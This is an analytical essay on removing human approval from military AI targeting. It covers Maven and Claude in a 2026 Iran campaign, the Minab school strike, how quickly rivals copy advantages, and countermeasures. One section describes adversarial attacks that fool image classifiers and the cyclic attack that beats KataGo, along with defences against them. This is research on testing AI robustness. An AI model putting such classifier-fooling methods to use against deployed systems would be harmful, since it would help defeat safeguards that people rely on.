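Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, go further and argue that people can make a machine-speed system work worse. In their account, sensors and drones produce decisions faster than officers can handle them, so a backlog forms. The delayed decisions rest on older information and disrupt coordination between the machines. Officers start to improvise. They may approve targets in bundles, accept whatever the software recommends, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. The officers are then only nominally in control, and the system is running in ways its designers never tested.

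Suppose software proposes a target every ten seconds and an officer needs 15 seconds to check each one. After an hour the software has proposed 360 targets and the officer has checked 240, leaving a backlog of 120. The newest proposal will wait half an hour to be checked, and by then a moving target will probably have gone.

Here, though, a second officer would clear the backlog. Hill and Gerras reply that everyone will be overloaded at once in an intense war, so help will be hard to find. That may be true, but armies can train more reviewers before a war, and software can discard weak proposals before anyone sees them. The case for removing the human is strongest when a single check takes longer than the time available, or when each decision depends on the one before it, because extra staff can't help in either situation.

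The evidence cited for rubber-stamping comes from Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. If the check adds nothing, dropping it would save 20 seconds per target without reducing safety. An army could instead make the check longer and approve fewer strikes. The better military option depends on whether the target will still be there in an hour, which can't be determined from the backlog alone.

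### Orientation and judgement

Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that Boyd put orientation at the centre of his loop, and that advocates of speed misread him when they treat it as a race through four equal steps. Orientation draws on experience and culture as well as new information, and it shapes what people look for, what they decide and how they act. A commander who has misunderstood the enemy gains nothing by going through the loop faster, because each cycle starts from the same mistake.

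Johnson also quotes Boyd, who held that the faster rhythm of an army's lower levels has to work within the slower rhythm of the levels above them, or the whole force loses its cohesion. A platoon can complete its decision cycle in minutes, while a headquarters that controls many units needs much longer. Machine-speed engagements in a campaign that generals rethink once a day could therefore produce a great deal of well-aimed fire with no clear purpose.

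Johnson thinks machines cannot answer some questions that only a state's leaders face, such as when to seek peace and which interests justify the deaths of its soldiers. Finishing engagements sooner does not resolve these questions, and it leaves leaders less time to think about them.

Johnson's case is weaker in two places. First, his 2022 description of AI as good mainly at narrow, routine tasks no longer fits the best systems. His point about the shortage of good data holds up better, because wars are still rare, unlike one another and full of deception. Second, speed and orientation are less separate than he suggests. Boyd thought a fast opponent was dangerous partly because it ruined the other side's picture of events, and a ship's crew facing a missile needs very little orientation. Johnson's argument applies much more to campaigns than to single engagements, but the claim that faster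 decisions win wars depends on success in engagements leading to success in campaigns.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Prediction and Judgment*, published in *International Security* in 2022. They describe AI as a technology that makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. A decision also needs data to predict from and judgement about what is worth doing. When one ingredient becomes easier to get, people use more of it and need more of whatever goes with it, as cheap printers increase the demand for ink. Easier prediction therefore makes good data and human judgement more valuable.

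In "Prediction and Judgment", Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay sort military tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgement. They argue that machines can safely decide by themselves where the data are good and the goal is clear. Missile defence at sea comes close to this case. Where the data are good but the judgement is hard, people and machines should work together, and where the data are poor and the judgement is hard, people should decide. They warn against "premature automation" of tasks with a clear goal but poor data, which are dangerous because they look easy to automate.

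This economic argument undermines the idea that a state wins simply by producing targets faster, since the extra targets are only as useful as the data and the purpose behind them. It doesn't prove that a human should approve every attack, because people can exercise judgement beforehand, when they write the rules that tell a machine what it may hit.

### Operation Epic Fury

The largest recent test of fast targeting began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Planners of the American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System software.

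Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone video for objects of interest. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, testified to Congress that better image recognition alone had not been enough, because analysts still had to move between eight disconnected screens. The larger gain came from putting the whole job into one program.

According to Klare, the current Maven system combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data into a single view of the battlefield. Users can ask for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. Maven then suggests which unit is best placed to attack and with what weapon. After the strike, it can use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. Klare reports that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to list and rank the targets.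 According to Air Force Times, the software also drafted a legal justification for each strike.

CENTCOM published running totals of the targets its forces had struck. These totals appear in Fox News' *US strikes target Iran's ballistic missile capabilities*, Israel National News, Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* and U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The last figure in the table is a White House count that Klare cites. The daily averages are rough because most of the totals are minimums.

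| Time since the start | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Just under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 300 |
| 10 days | More than 5,000 | 500 |
| 29 days | More than 11,000 | 300 |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | 200 |

The first day's high count is poor evidence of how quickly Maven finds new targets, because planners had probably prepared many of those targets before the war. The later decline, to 200 a day in the fifth week, is more informative. The software presumably didn't get slower, so the decline more likely reflects limits on aircraft or weapons, or a shortage of worthwhile targets.

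By the official account, people approved all the strikes in Epic Fury. Cooper said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, according to DefenseScoop. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of attack and AI that controls it. In the official account, AI only supported the attacks in Epic Fury, which makes the operation a test of faster targeting under human approval. No evidence has emerged that American forces delegated the decision to bomb.

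Cooper's statement doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets, because it's unclear how many reviewers there were or how much they had done before the war. At a thousand targets in 24 hours, a single officer reviewing them all would have had about 86 seconds for each, while 50 officers working in parallel would have had 72 minutes. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

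### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts range from 156 to at least 175.

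The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. American forces were attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building. CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Defense One reported that a fence had separated the school from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

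AI's contribution is disputed. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed human error in wartime. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Semafor added that reviewers who did not compare new satellite pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

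Later reports attributed a larger role to the software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed CNN's finding that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. In October, Bloomberg's sources inside the review said that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that Maven had therefore recommended it for attack. They said some CENTCOM staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which summarised the investigation, notes that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and that Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the strike. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

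All of this comes from anonymous sources, and officials have not confirmed it. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

Defense One's writer inferred that Maven lets targeting run faster than humans can validate it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence, it turned that intelligence into an attack at unprecedented speed and left fewer chances to verify it. Both claims are plausible, though neither writer had access to records of how long anyone spent on the school. Crootof (2026) describes Minab as one of a series of preventable American tragedies, this time "with an AI twist". In Afghanistan, one US strike killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and another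 killed ten civilians in 2021.

If the October reports are correct, a database was wrong, software passed the error on, and a person approved it. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the goal was clear but the data were poor. Removing that person would not have corrected the database. More time might have helped, and time was available, because the building had been separate from the base for at least nine years. For fixed targets like this one, most of the checking can happen before a war starts, and skipping it has almost no military value.

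Minab is therefore a serious objection to relying on a hurried human check, but it supports improving the check as much as removing it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, said that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up existing errors. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody checks the results afterwards (quoted in O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

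### What the campaign achieved

In military terms, the opening succeeded. The strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and dozens of senior officials in one day. By the end of March, CENTCOM reported that it had damaged or destroyed more than 150 Iranian vessels. The White House count includes more than 2,000 command posts and related sites and 1,500 air defence targets.

President Trump had wanted more than that. Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, lists among Trump's aims the destruction of Iran's ballistic missile capabilities and a guarantee that Iran would never have a nuclear weapon. The two governments signed a memorandum in June that was supposed to end the war, but fighting resumed in July around the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Six months after the war began, AP's *After six months of war in Iran*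 (2026) reported no way out in sight.

By late November the talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was claiming control of the strait and responsibility for attacks on ships that used it. Khamenei's son now leads Iran.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Events in July support his criticism. Cooper recommended ending the bombing around Hormuz because his forces had already hit most of the targets chosen for it, according to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), relaying an Axios report. He said two weeks of strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. He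 thought that going further would require the United States to resume major combat and attack the remaining fifth of the targets identified for Epic Fury.

If the 13,000 targets already struck were four fifths of the total, about 3,250 remained. At the average pace of the first 38 days, American forces could have attacked the rest in under ten days. A political decision stopped the campaign before they did, and faster approvals would not have changed that.

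Ammunition was a further limit. The same report says that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately warned that a shortage of interceptors could make it harder to protect American forces and allies. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026) also describes depleted stocks of Tomahawk cruise missiles and other long-range weapons. By Cooper's count, US forces used at least one munition per target struck in the first 100 hours, so faster targeting also depleted the stockpile faster.

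Geography helped Iran. The Strait of Hormuz is less than 40 km wide at its narrowest, so a cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second from the shore can reach any ship there in a little over two minutes. Iran doesn't need many launchers to frighten tanker crews. If it lost 95 per cent of 1,000 missiles and drones within range, the remaining 50 might still deter a shipowner from risking a tanker. Finding the last few, which Iran has hidden best, is an intelligence problem.

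The political aims were even harder to achieve by bombing. American forces could kill a leader in hours, but they could not choose his successor or make the successor accept terms. O'Connor notes that the United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, with less decisive results than in its quick victories in Grenada, Panama and the 1991 Gulf War.

### How far the case reaches

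Iran is a single case, and nobody knows how the campaign would have gone without Maven. It might have been slower, more Americans might have died, or more Iranian launchers might have escaped. Iran was also much weaker in the air, so the two sides were not racing to decide first. An advocate of delegation could fairly say that speed worked wherever the United States used it, and that politicians then asked for something no air campaign could deliver.

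But advocates of delegation have to explain what it would have added. American forces ran short of interceptors and designated targets, and there are no reports that they ran short of officers to approve strikes. Without the approvals, they would have run into the same shortages a little sooner.

Speed would matter more in a war with a narrow aim and a short deadline. Suppose an attacker needs six hours to land an army on an island, using 100 ships. If the defender sinks one ship every five minutes, it sinks 72 in that time. At one every three minutes, it sinks all 100 within five hours, and the invasion fails before stockpiles or public opinion have much effect. The defender would then achieve its political aim directly by winning enough engagements, though a nuclear-armed attacker could still threaten to escalate.

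Most of that improvement would have to come from better sensors, more launchers and faster planning. If the defender removed only a 15-second human check from each five-minute attack, it would sink 75 ships instead of 72. Sinking three more ships could decide a very close battle, but 25 would still get through.

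## How quickly can a rival copy the advantage?

A defender that sinks three more ships by dropping human approval keeps that advantage only until its opponent drops human approval too. How long that takes depends on what the opponent has to copy and how much of it the opponent already has.

### What there is to copy

A lead in delegation has at least six parts, which spread at very different speeds.

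| Part of the lead | How a rival gets it | What slows the rival down |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writes, buys or steals it | Fitting it to other weapons and testing it |
| Training data | Collects or steals it | Finding examples of its own enemy's equipment |
| Sensors | Buys civilian parts or builds military ones | Making good radars and heat-sensing cameras |
| Chips | Buys, makes or smuggles them | Export controls and the cost of training AI |
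| Trained units | Runs exercises | Learning when to trust the machines |
| Doctrine (how a force plans to fight) | Experiments, or watches the leader | Officers whose jobs would lose importance |

Software can spread fastest, since a thief can copy a finished program in hours, but the stolen copy may be less useful to the thief. American software for recognising targets has presumably learned mostly from pictures of Chinese and Russian equipment, so China would need to retrain a stolen copy to recognise American equipment. Software that flies a drone or coordinates a swarm is more useful to steal, because it works in much the same way whoever the enemy is.

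The political scientist Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that training an algorithm can take a great deal of computing power, while running it afterward takes far less. A shortage of chips could therefore slow a rival's own research without stopping it from using an algorithm it had stolen.

The slowest part usually sets the response lag. Suppose a rival needs one month to steal the software, six to retrain and test it, 12 to build the drones, and 18 to train the units that will use them. If it builds the drones and trains the units while it prepares the software, it catches up in 18 months. If it has to finish each job before starting the next, it needs 37 months. A rival that already has the drones and trained units needs only seven.

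### Is autonomy just software?

Altmann and Sauer doubt that a technological edge in autonomous weapons would last. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs ores, centrifuges and other exotic equipment, which other governments can try to keep from it. Autonomous weapons depend much more on commercial products. Their example is lidar, the laser sensor that self-driving cars use to sense their surroundings, whose price had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars when they wrote.

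They describe the remaining component, the software, as "effortlessly copied" and easy to steal over a computer network. They thought that in 2017 a country could already convert a remotely controlled drone to fire by itself when it recognised a simple pattern. If one leading state deployed autonomous weapons, others would very likely follow.

They also accept that a system's abilities depend largely on its sensors and weapons, and that a crude version could not fight the forces of a near-equal head-on. So their argument is better support for the claim that delegation will spread than for the claim that the leader will lose its edge. Many states could build a machine that picks its own targets, but most of them might lose to the leader's.

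Their figures on armed drones could suggest that rivals copy quickly or slowly. The number of countries developing them rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. That is a fivefold increase, but only about one new country every two years, even though armed drones are simpler than a swarm that chooses its own targets. Some countries may not have wanted armed drones, so the slow spread doesn't prove that they were hard to build.

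*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2018) gives the best reason to expect slower copying. It argues that weapons are now so much more complex that they are harder to imitate than they were a century ago, despite global trade and computer espionage. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's best within a few years. China has had a much harder time copying American stealth fighters. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and the Gillis judged in 2018 that China was still struggling to match American jets.

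Software is part of what makes the advantage hard to copy. In an article for War on the Rocks, the Gillis describe 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, a program of five million lines would have nearly 30,000 defects, any of which could matter. A rival that steals the finished program also gets the corrections, but adapting the program to a different aircraft introduces new errors, and the rival doesn't have the engineers who understood the old ones.

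How far this applies to delegation depends on the weapon. A stealth fighter needs special materials, a carefully shaped body and excellent engines, and a rival can't get any of these by stealing files. Horowitz treats stealth as an outlier that has proved uniquely hard to copy. A cheap drone that recognises a truck is much closer to what Altmann and Sauer had in mind, while a network that coordinates aircraft, ships and satellites at machine speed is closer to the Gillis' fighter. The network would also give its owner a larger advantage than the drone would, so the largest advantages are probably the slowest to copy.

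### Money and organisation

Under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, a military's ability to follow a leader in adopting an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far the organisation has to change to use it. Expensive hardware and technology with no civilian market spread slowly. Reorganisation is hardest when it changes a force's understanding of its purpose or threatens the people who run the force, such as the pilots in an air force.

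Two of his examples show how much organisation can matter. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and mass an army quickly. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate aircraft carriers in the American way and failed. It could build the ships and aircraft but found it too difficult to operate them together at sea.

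Horowitz argues that first-mover advantages in AI would be short if the important military uses stay close to commercial products, because companies in many countries would spread the technology. Leads would last longer if those uses depend on research that only armed forces do. Image recognition has obvious civilian uses, but software that manages a battle at machine speed has few, although software for running a large factory is fairly similar. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leans towards short leads in most areas because AI has so many uses.

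He also explains why some automation meets little resistance. Project Maven's early video-sorting software threatened no powerful group of officers. The X-47B, an experimental jet that could land on an aircraft carrier by itself, might have led to a replacement for crewed strike aircraft, but the US Navy chose instead to buy a refuelling drone that supports crewed jets.

The theory is hard to use for predicting who will follow quickly, because organisational flexibility is hard to measure in advance. Critics writing for H-Diplo, a forum for scholars of international history, object that Horowitz measured it by an organisation's age when size would have been better. That dispute was about terrorist groups and suicide bombing, but the choice of measure matters for armies too. The US Air Force is younger and much smaller than the Chinese armed forces, while the US Army is far older, so ranking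 these organisations by age could give a different order from ranking them by size.

*Engines of Power*, a study that compares AI with electricity, adds a country's industry to the list of what a follower needs. It reports that Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but did not gain a lasting lead in the underlying technology. Russia's electrical industry was too weak to make full use of electricity in war, and Britain, with a stronger industry, led in military electrification.

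### Removing approval from a system that already works

Both arguments are mainly about acquiring autonomous weapons. Delegating targeting decisions is a much smaller step for a state that has held back from doing so, because it already has the technology. Horowitz notes that a remotely piloted Reaper drone and a version flown by an algorithm would look the same from outside, because they would differ only in software. Altmann and Sauer, discussing how inspectors might verify a ban, say autonomy might be just a checkbox on a screen.

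Suppose two states have equally good drones and targeting software, and officers in both approve every attack. One removes the approvals at the start of a war. Its rival already has the technology to do the same, and might follow within days if it has tested the automatic mode and trained its crews to supervise it. If it has never tested the mode, it can still switch it on, but it may start shooting at its own aircraft. A state can therefore shorten its response lag by testing and training in peacetime, while its officers still approve every attack.

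Preparation includes learning how far to trust the machines. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how opinion of a new technology often fails to match its performance. People may overestimate it during an early period of hype, then underestimate it during a later "trust gap". He is writing mainly about nuclear forces, but the pattern would also affect how rivals copy other military systems. During the hype, a rival may rush to imitate a system that is weakening its owner. During a trust gap, its officers may leave a working automatic mode switched off, which prolongs the leader's advantage for no technical reason.

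### Four earlier leads

Several new weapons of the early twentieth century have clear dates for both the leader's first use and a rival's response with the same kind of weapon. To match the four below, rivals had to copy different things: heavy industry for battleships, chemistry for gas, a new vehicle for tanks, and a new way of fighting for aircraft carriers.

| Weapon | Leader | Answer in kind | Lag | What the leader gained meanwhile |
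|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 months | No battle against Germany in which to use it |
| Chlorine gas | Germany, April 1915 | Britain, September 1915 | 5 months | A gap in the Allied line that it could not exploit |
| Tank | Britain, September 1916 | Germany, March 1918 | 18 months | Some local breakthroughs |
| Aircraft carrier with a full-length deck | Britain, September 1918 | United States, March 1922 | 42 months | Very little |

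HMS Dreadnought carried ten big guns of the same size and used steam turbines, which made older battleships obsolete. Other countries soon followed, partly by copying it and partly because some were already working on the same idea. The US Congress had authorised two battleships with a similar arrangement of guns in March 1905, seven months before Britain began building the Dreadnought. When several countries are working on the same idea, keeping the leader's designs secret can't stop its rivals from catching up.

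HMS Dreadnought also devalued Britain's own fleet of older battleships, which was the largest in the world. Military Strategy Magazine uses the term "Dreadnought effect" for new weapons that do the most damage to the dominant arms of the state that introduces them. Amir Husain suggests that an old fighter without a cockpit might match a new one with a pilot. If he is right, such aircraft would have the same effect on the US Air Force.

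Britain still had roughly 50 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany when war began in 1914. It owed this remaining lead more to its shipyards and money than to having built dreadnoughts first. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, Britain had once measured its fleet against those of France and Russia combined, but by the 1910s it used Germany's alone. Copying the leader's best weapon can also be a poor response to it. Germany concentrated on matching British battleships and neglected submarines, which proved more effective in the war.

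The first uses of gas and tanks in war show how the side that gets a weapon first can waste the surprise. At Ypres in April 1915, chlorine drove Allied troops out of several kilometres of trench, but the Germans had treated the attack as a trial and had too few reserves ready to advance through the gap. The British first used tanks in September 1916, when they had only about 50 available. In both cases the enemy learned about the weapon before its owner had enough of it, or enough troops behind it, to win a major victory.

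Germany took 18 months to field a tank, but it never matched the Allied tank force during the war. It built only about 20 tanks of its own design, while Britain and France built thousands. Even so, tanks alone could not keep an advance going. The British attacked at Amiens in August 1918 with more than 400 tanks and had six fit to fight four days later.

Britain invented the aircraft carrier but lost its lead because it misunderstood what the ship could do. Horowitz explains that the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first saw carriers mainly as a source of aircraft to spot for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, copied the ship in about four years and then overtook Britain by using it as a mobile airfield.

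These four cases are too few to establish a typical response lag for delegation, and they are famous ones with convenient dates. The lags would also be different if they measured how long a rival took to match the whole force instead of a single ship or attack. Wars speed up copying, which helps to explain why gas and tanks spread faster than battleships and carriers. Drone units in Ukraine adapt to each other within weeks or months. The cases also include only leads that rivals eventually matched, which leaves out rivals who lost before they could catch up. Prussia's new way of moving armies, for example, helped it defeat Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and other armies copied it afterwards.

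A state using software might also avoid the mistake made at Ypres. It could develop an automatic mode in secret, install it on every drone it owns, and switch it on everywhere on the first day of a war. Its rival would then first face the mode at full scale, with no earlier small trial to learn from. But a secret mode is hard to test realistically, so its owner would also be taking a large risk.

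### A race measured in millionths of a second

Horowitz expects pressure to race whether the technology spreads slowly or quickly. Each rival fears that the other will gain a lead it cannot close if copying is slow, and has to keep moving to stay level if copying is fast. Even a lead that soon disappears can attract heavy spending, as it does among high-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second.

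*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices should move together, but when the price jumps in Chicago, the New York price is out of date for an instant, and whoever first trades at the old price makes an almost certain profit.

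The three economists used exchange records from 2005 to 2011, timed to the millisecond. As traders competed to be faster, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to seven in 2011. The typical profit per opportunity stayed about the same, and the number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. The economists estimated that this pair of investments was worth about $75 million a year to traders.

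There is still profit in being faster because it depends on beating other traders, whatever the absolute speed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to less than ten. Traders who had paid to use the cable then needed the microwave links, and were no further ahead of one another than before.

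That study could not show who lost the races, because ordinary market data leave out orders that arrive too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) solved this with data obtained through a legal power of British regulators. The data contain every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or to cancel an old offer before somebody took it. The times are accurate to a millionth of a second.

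The researchers found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the next trader by five to ten millionths of a second. These races made up about 22 per cent of all trading in those shares. An average race was worth only about £2, but the races added up to more than £100,000 a day across the 100 companies. The researchers estimated that such races were worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

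Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and accounted for 87 per cent of the losses. None of them always won, but almost no other firm could compete with them. Altmann and Sauer's prediction fits these six, which were closely matched, while Horowitz's theory fits the other firms, which lacked the money, the skilled people or the wish to take part. If delegation spreads in the same way, the United States and China might both move well ahead of smaller states but struggle to keep a lead over each other for long.

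Both studies support the idea that an incentive to be faster can persist after each advantage has gone. They are less clear about how brief the advantages are. A price stayed out of date for seven milliseconds, but a trading firm's technical lead over its competitors could last for months or years. Aquilina and colleagues cite Swedish evidence that relatively fast firms earn significantly more, so at least some leads last long enough to be profitable. The cable is a better parallel to a military response lag, but it is only one example.

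### Where trading and war differ

A regulator can change the rules of a market. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together at a single price, for instance every tenth of a second. A trader who is ten millionths of a second ahead would then almost never benefit. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut the market's cost of trading, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17 per cent. States at war have no regulator to impose such a rule. They also have no regulator to make them hand over records of their failed attacks, so they know less about their races than traders do.

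Tiny differences in speed also matter less in war than in trading. An exchange handles orders one at a time, so the first to arrive can take the whole profit. Two missiles launched a hundredth of a second apart will usually both arrive. Once an army can make decisions in a second during a ten-minute strike, halving that time gains it almost nothing. Militaries could therefore run out of useful speed improvements while traders would still benefit from theirs, although faster decisions would keep helping for longer in close-range defence and dogfights.

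The largest difference between trading and war is that the loser in war may be unable to try again. A trader who loses a race misses about £2, or at least about £7 in the most valuable tenth of races, and can try again a minute later. A navy that loses its carriers in the first hour may have nothing left to use after that. A short lead can therefore be worth far more in war than in trading, if the side that holds it can win something permanent before its rival responds.

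The fall of France in 1940 is the extreme case of a rival having too little time to copy an advantage. Horowitz points out that both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and that the German advantage lay in a new way of using them together. The French could in principle have copied it with equipment they already owned, but the campaign was over in six weeks.

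## Can a slower side defeat a faster one with countermeasures?

A country that can't copy a faster rival in time, as France could not copy the German way of fighting, may still be able to make that rival's speed less useful. Picking a target in a tenth of a second doesn't help if the target is an inflatable tank, or if a jammer sends the missile into an empty field. Countermeasures can interfere with a weapon's sensors, navigation or radio links, present it with more targets than it can handle, or limit the damage it can do in a first strike. A country can use nearly all of them while its officers still approve every attack.

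### Fooling the sensors

Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and dummy guns, which confuse people as well as target-recognition software, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Suppose an army surrounds each real launcher with nine decoys that enemy sensors cannot tell apart from it. An enemy with 100 missiles will destroy about ten launchers, even if every missile hits, whether it fires them in an hour or a week.

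A good decoy has to look real on heat cameras and radar as well as to the eye, and somebody has to move it now and then. The attacker can respond with a second kind of sensor, such as a heat camera, which can show whether a vehicle has run its engine recently. The defender then has to put a heater in the decoy. CSIS reports that software can spot some decoys that fool people but needs a steady supply of new pictures as the enemy changes its methods.

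Attackers also hide from sensors. *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026) describes an assessment that some Russian drones may evade Ukraine's acoustic sensors, which listen for engines, by flying the last part of their route silently.

A subtler method is to craft an image or object that fools a classifier, the software that identifies what a picture shows. Slight changes to a picture can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and a person can fool some classifiers by wearing a printed image. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, note that good models are expensive to train, so developers are tempted to take a public one and retrain it on military pictures. They add that the retraining changes only a small part of the network, so the original weaknesses probably remain, and an enemy can download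 the same public model and search it for them.

Feldman and colleagues recommend using several different models for the same job and rebuilding them regularly, so that a trick that works against one does not work against them all. Running several models is hard on a cheap drone, whose small chip may barely be able to run one.

### Simple tricks against superhuman Go programs

Experiments with the board game Go suggest that skill alone gives software little protection against being fooled. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning by any means.

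Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all. The researchers then added a rule against early passing and trained the attacker again. It found what they call the cyclic attack, which lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the attacker captures it.

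The cyclic attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It also won 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million steps before each move. Its play was otherwise so weak that it lost to amateurs. Human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat KataGo without computer help.

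Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developer had already used, added positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but after the researchers retrained the attacker with 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence, it won 92 per cent of games.

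They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The last attacker still won 42 per cent of games when the defender searched very deeply. A new attacker, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games against a moderate search setting, but only 4 per cent when the defender searched eight times as much before each move. Extra search time can therefore be a partial defence, though there may not be enough time for it when a weapon must fire within half a second.

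Finally, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was to blame. It lost 78 per cent of its games to a retrained cyclic attacker.

In the nine-round experiment, however, the defenders had one advantage, because finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them once they were known. A trick of this kind may therefore work very well until the other side notices it and trains against it.

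Some of this should carry over to weapons. Tseng and colleagues argue that it ought to be easy to build a robust program for Go, because the game allows few moves and the programs are far better than people. An enemy on a battlefield has many more ways to confuse a program.

The researchers could run a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, but an army usually cannot do that with its enemy's drones. It might capture one that failed to explode, though CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to stop Russia from studying it. Attacks work less well without a copy to practise on. The original cyclic attacker won only 2.5 per cent of games against the program with the new kind of network, even when that program played at a weaker setting. A pattern painted on a truck also has to work through dust and rain and from whatever angle the drone arrives, whereas a Go move is exact.

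The amateurs' easy wins show that people and programs make different mistakes. An officer who glances at a picture may catch an error that software would miss. Human approval can therefore have some military value, because a force that drops it becomes easier to trick.

### Jamming satellite guidance

Many guided weapons navigate by satellite signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Thomas Withington, quoted in RUSI's *Russia's jamming of American weapons in Ukraine* (2024), describes jamming as blasting the receiver with noise until it loses the satellite signals. Spoofing sends false signals so that the receiver calculates the wrong position.

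The best-known example is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers itself by GPS. In May 2024 the Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments in which more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023 and fewer than 10 per cent did several months later. Ukraine stopped using them. When the hit rate falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the average number of shells a gun crew needs for each hit rises from two to ten.

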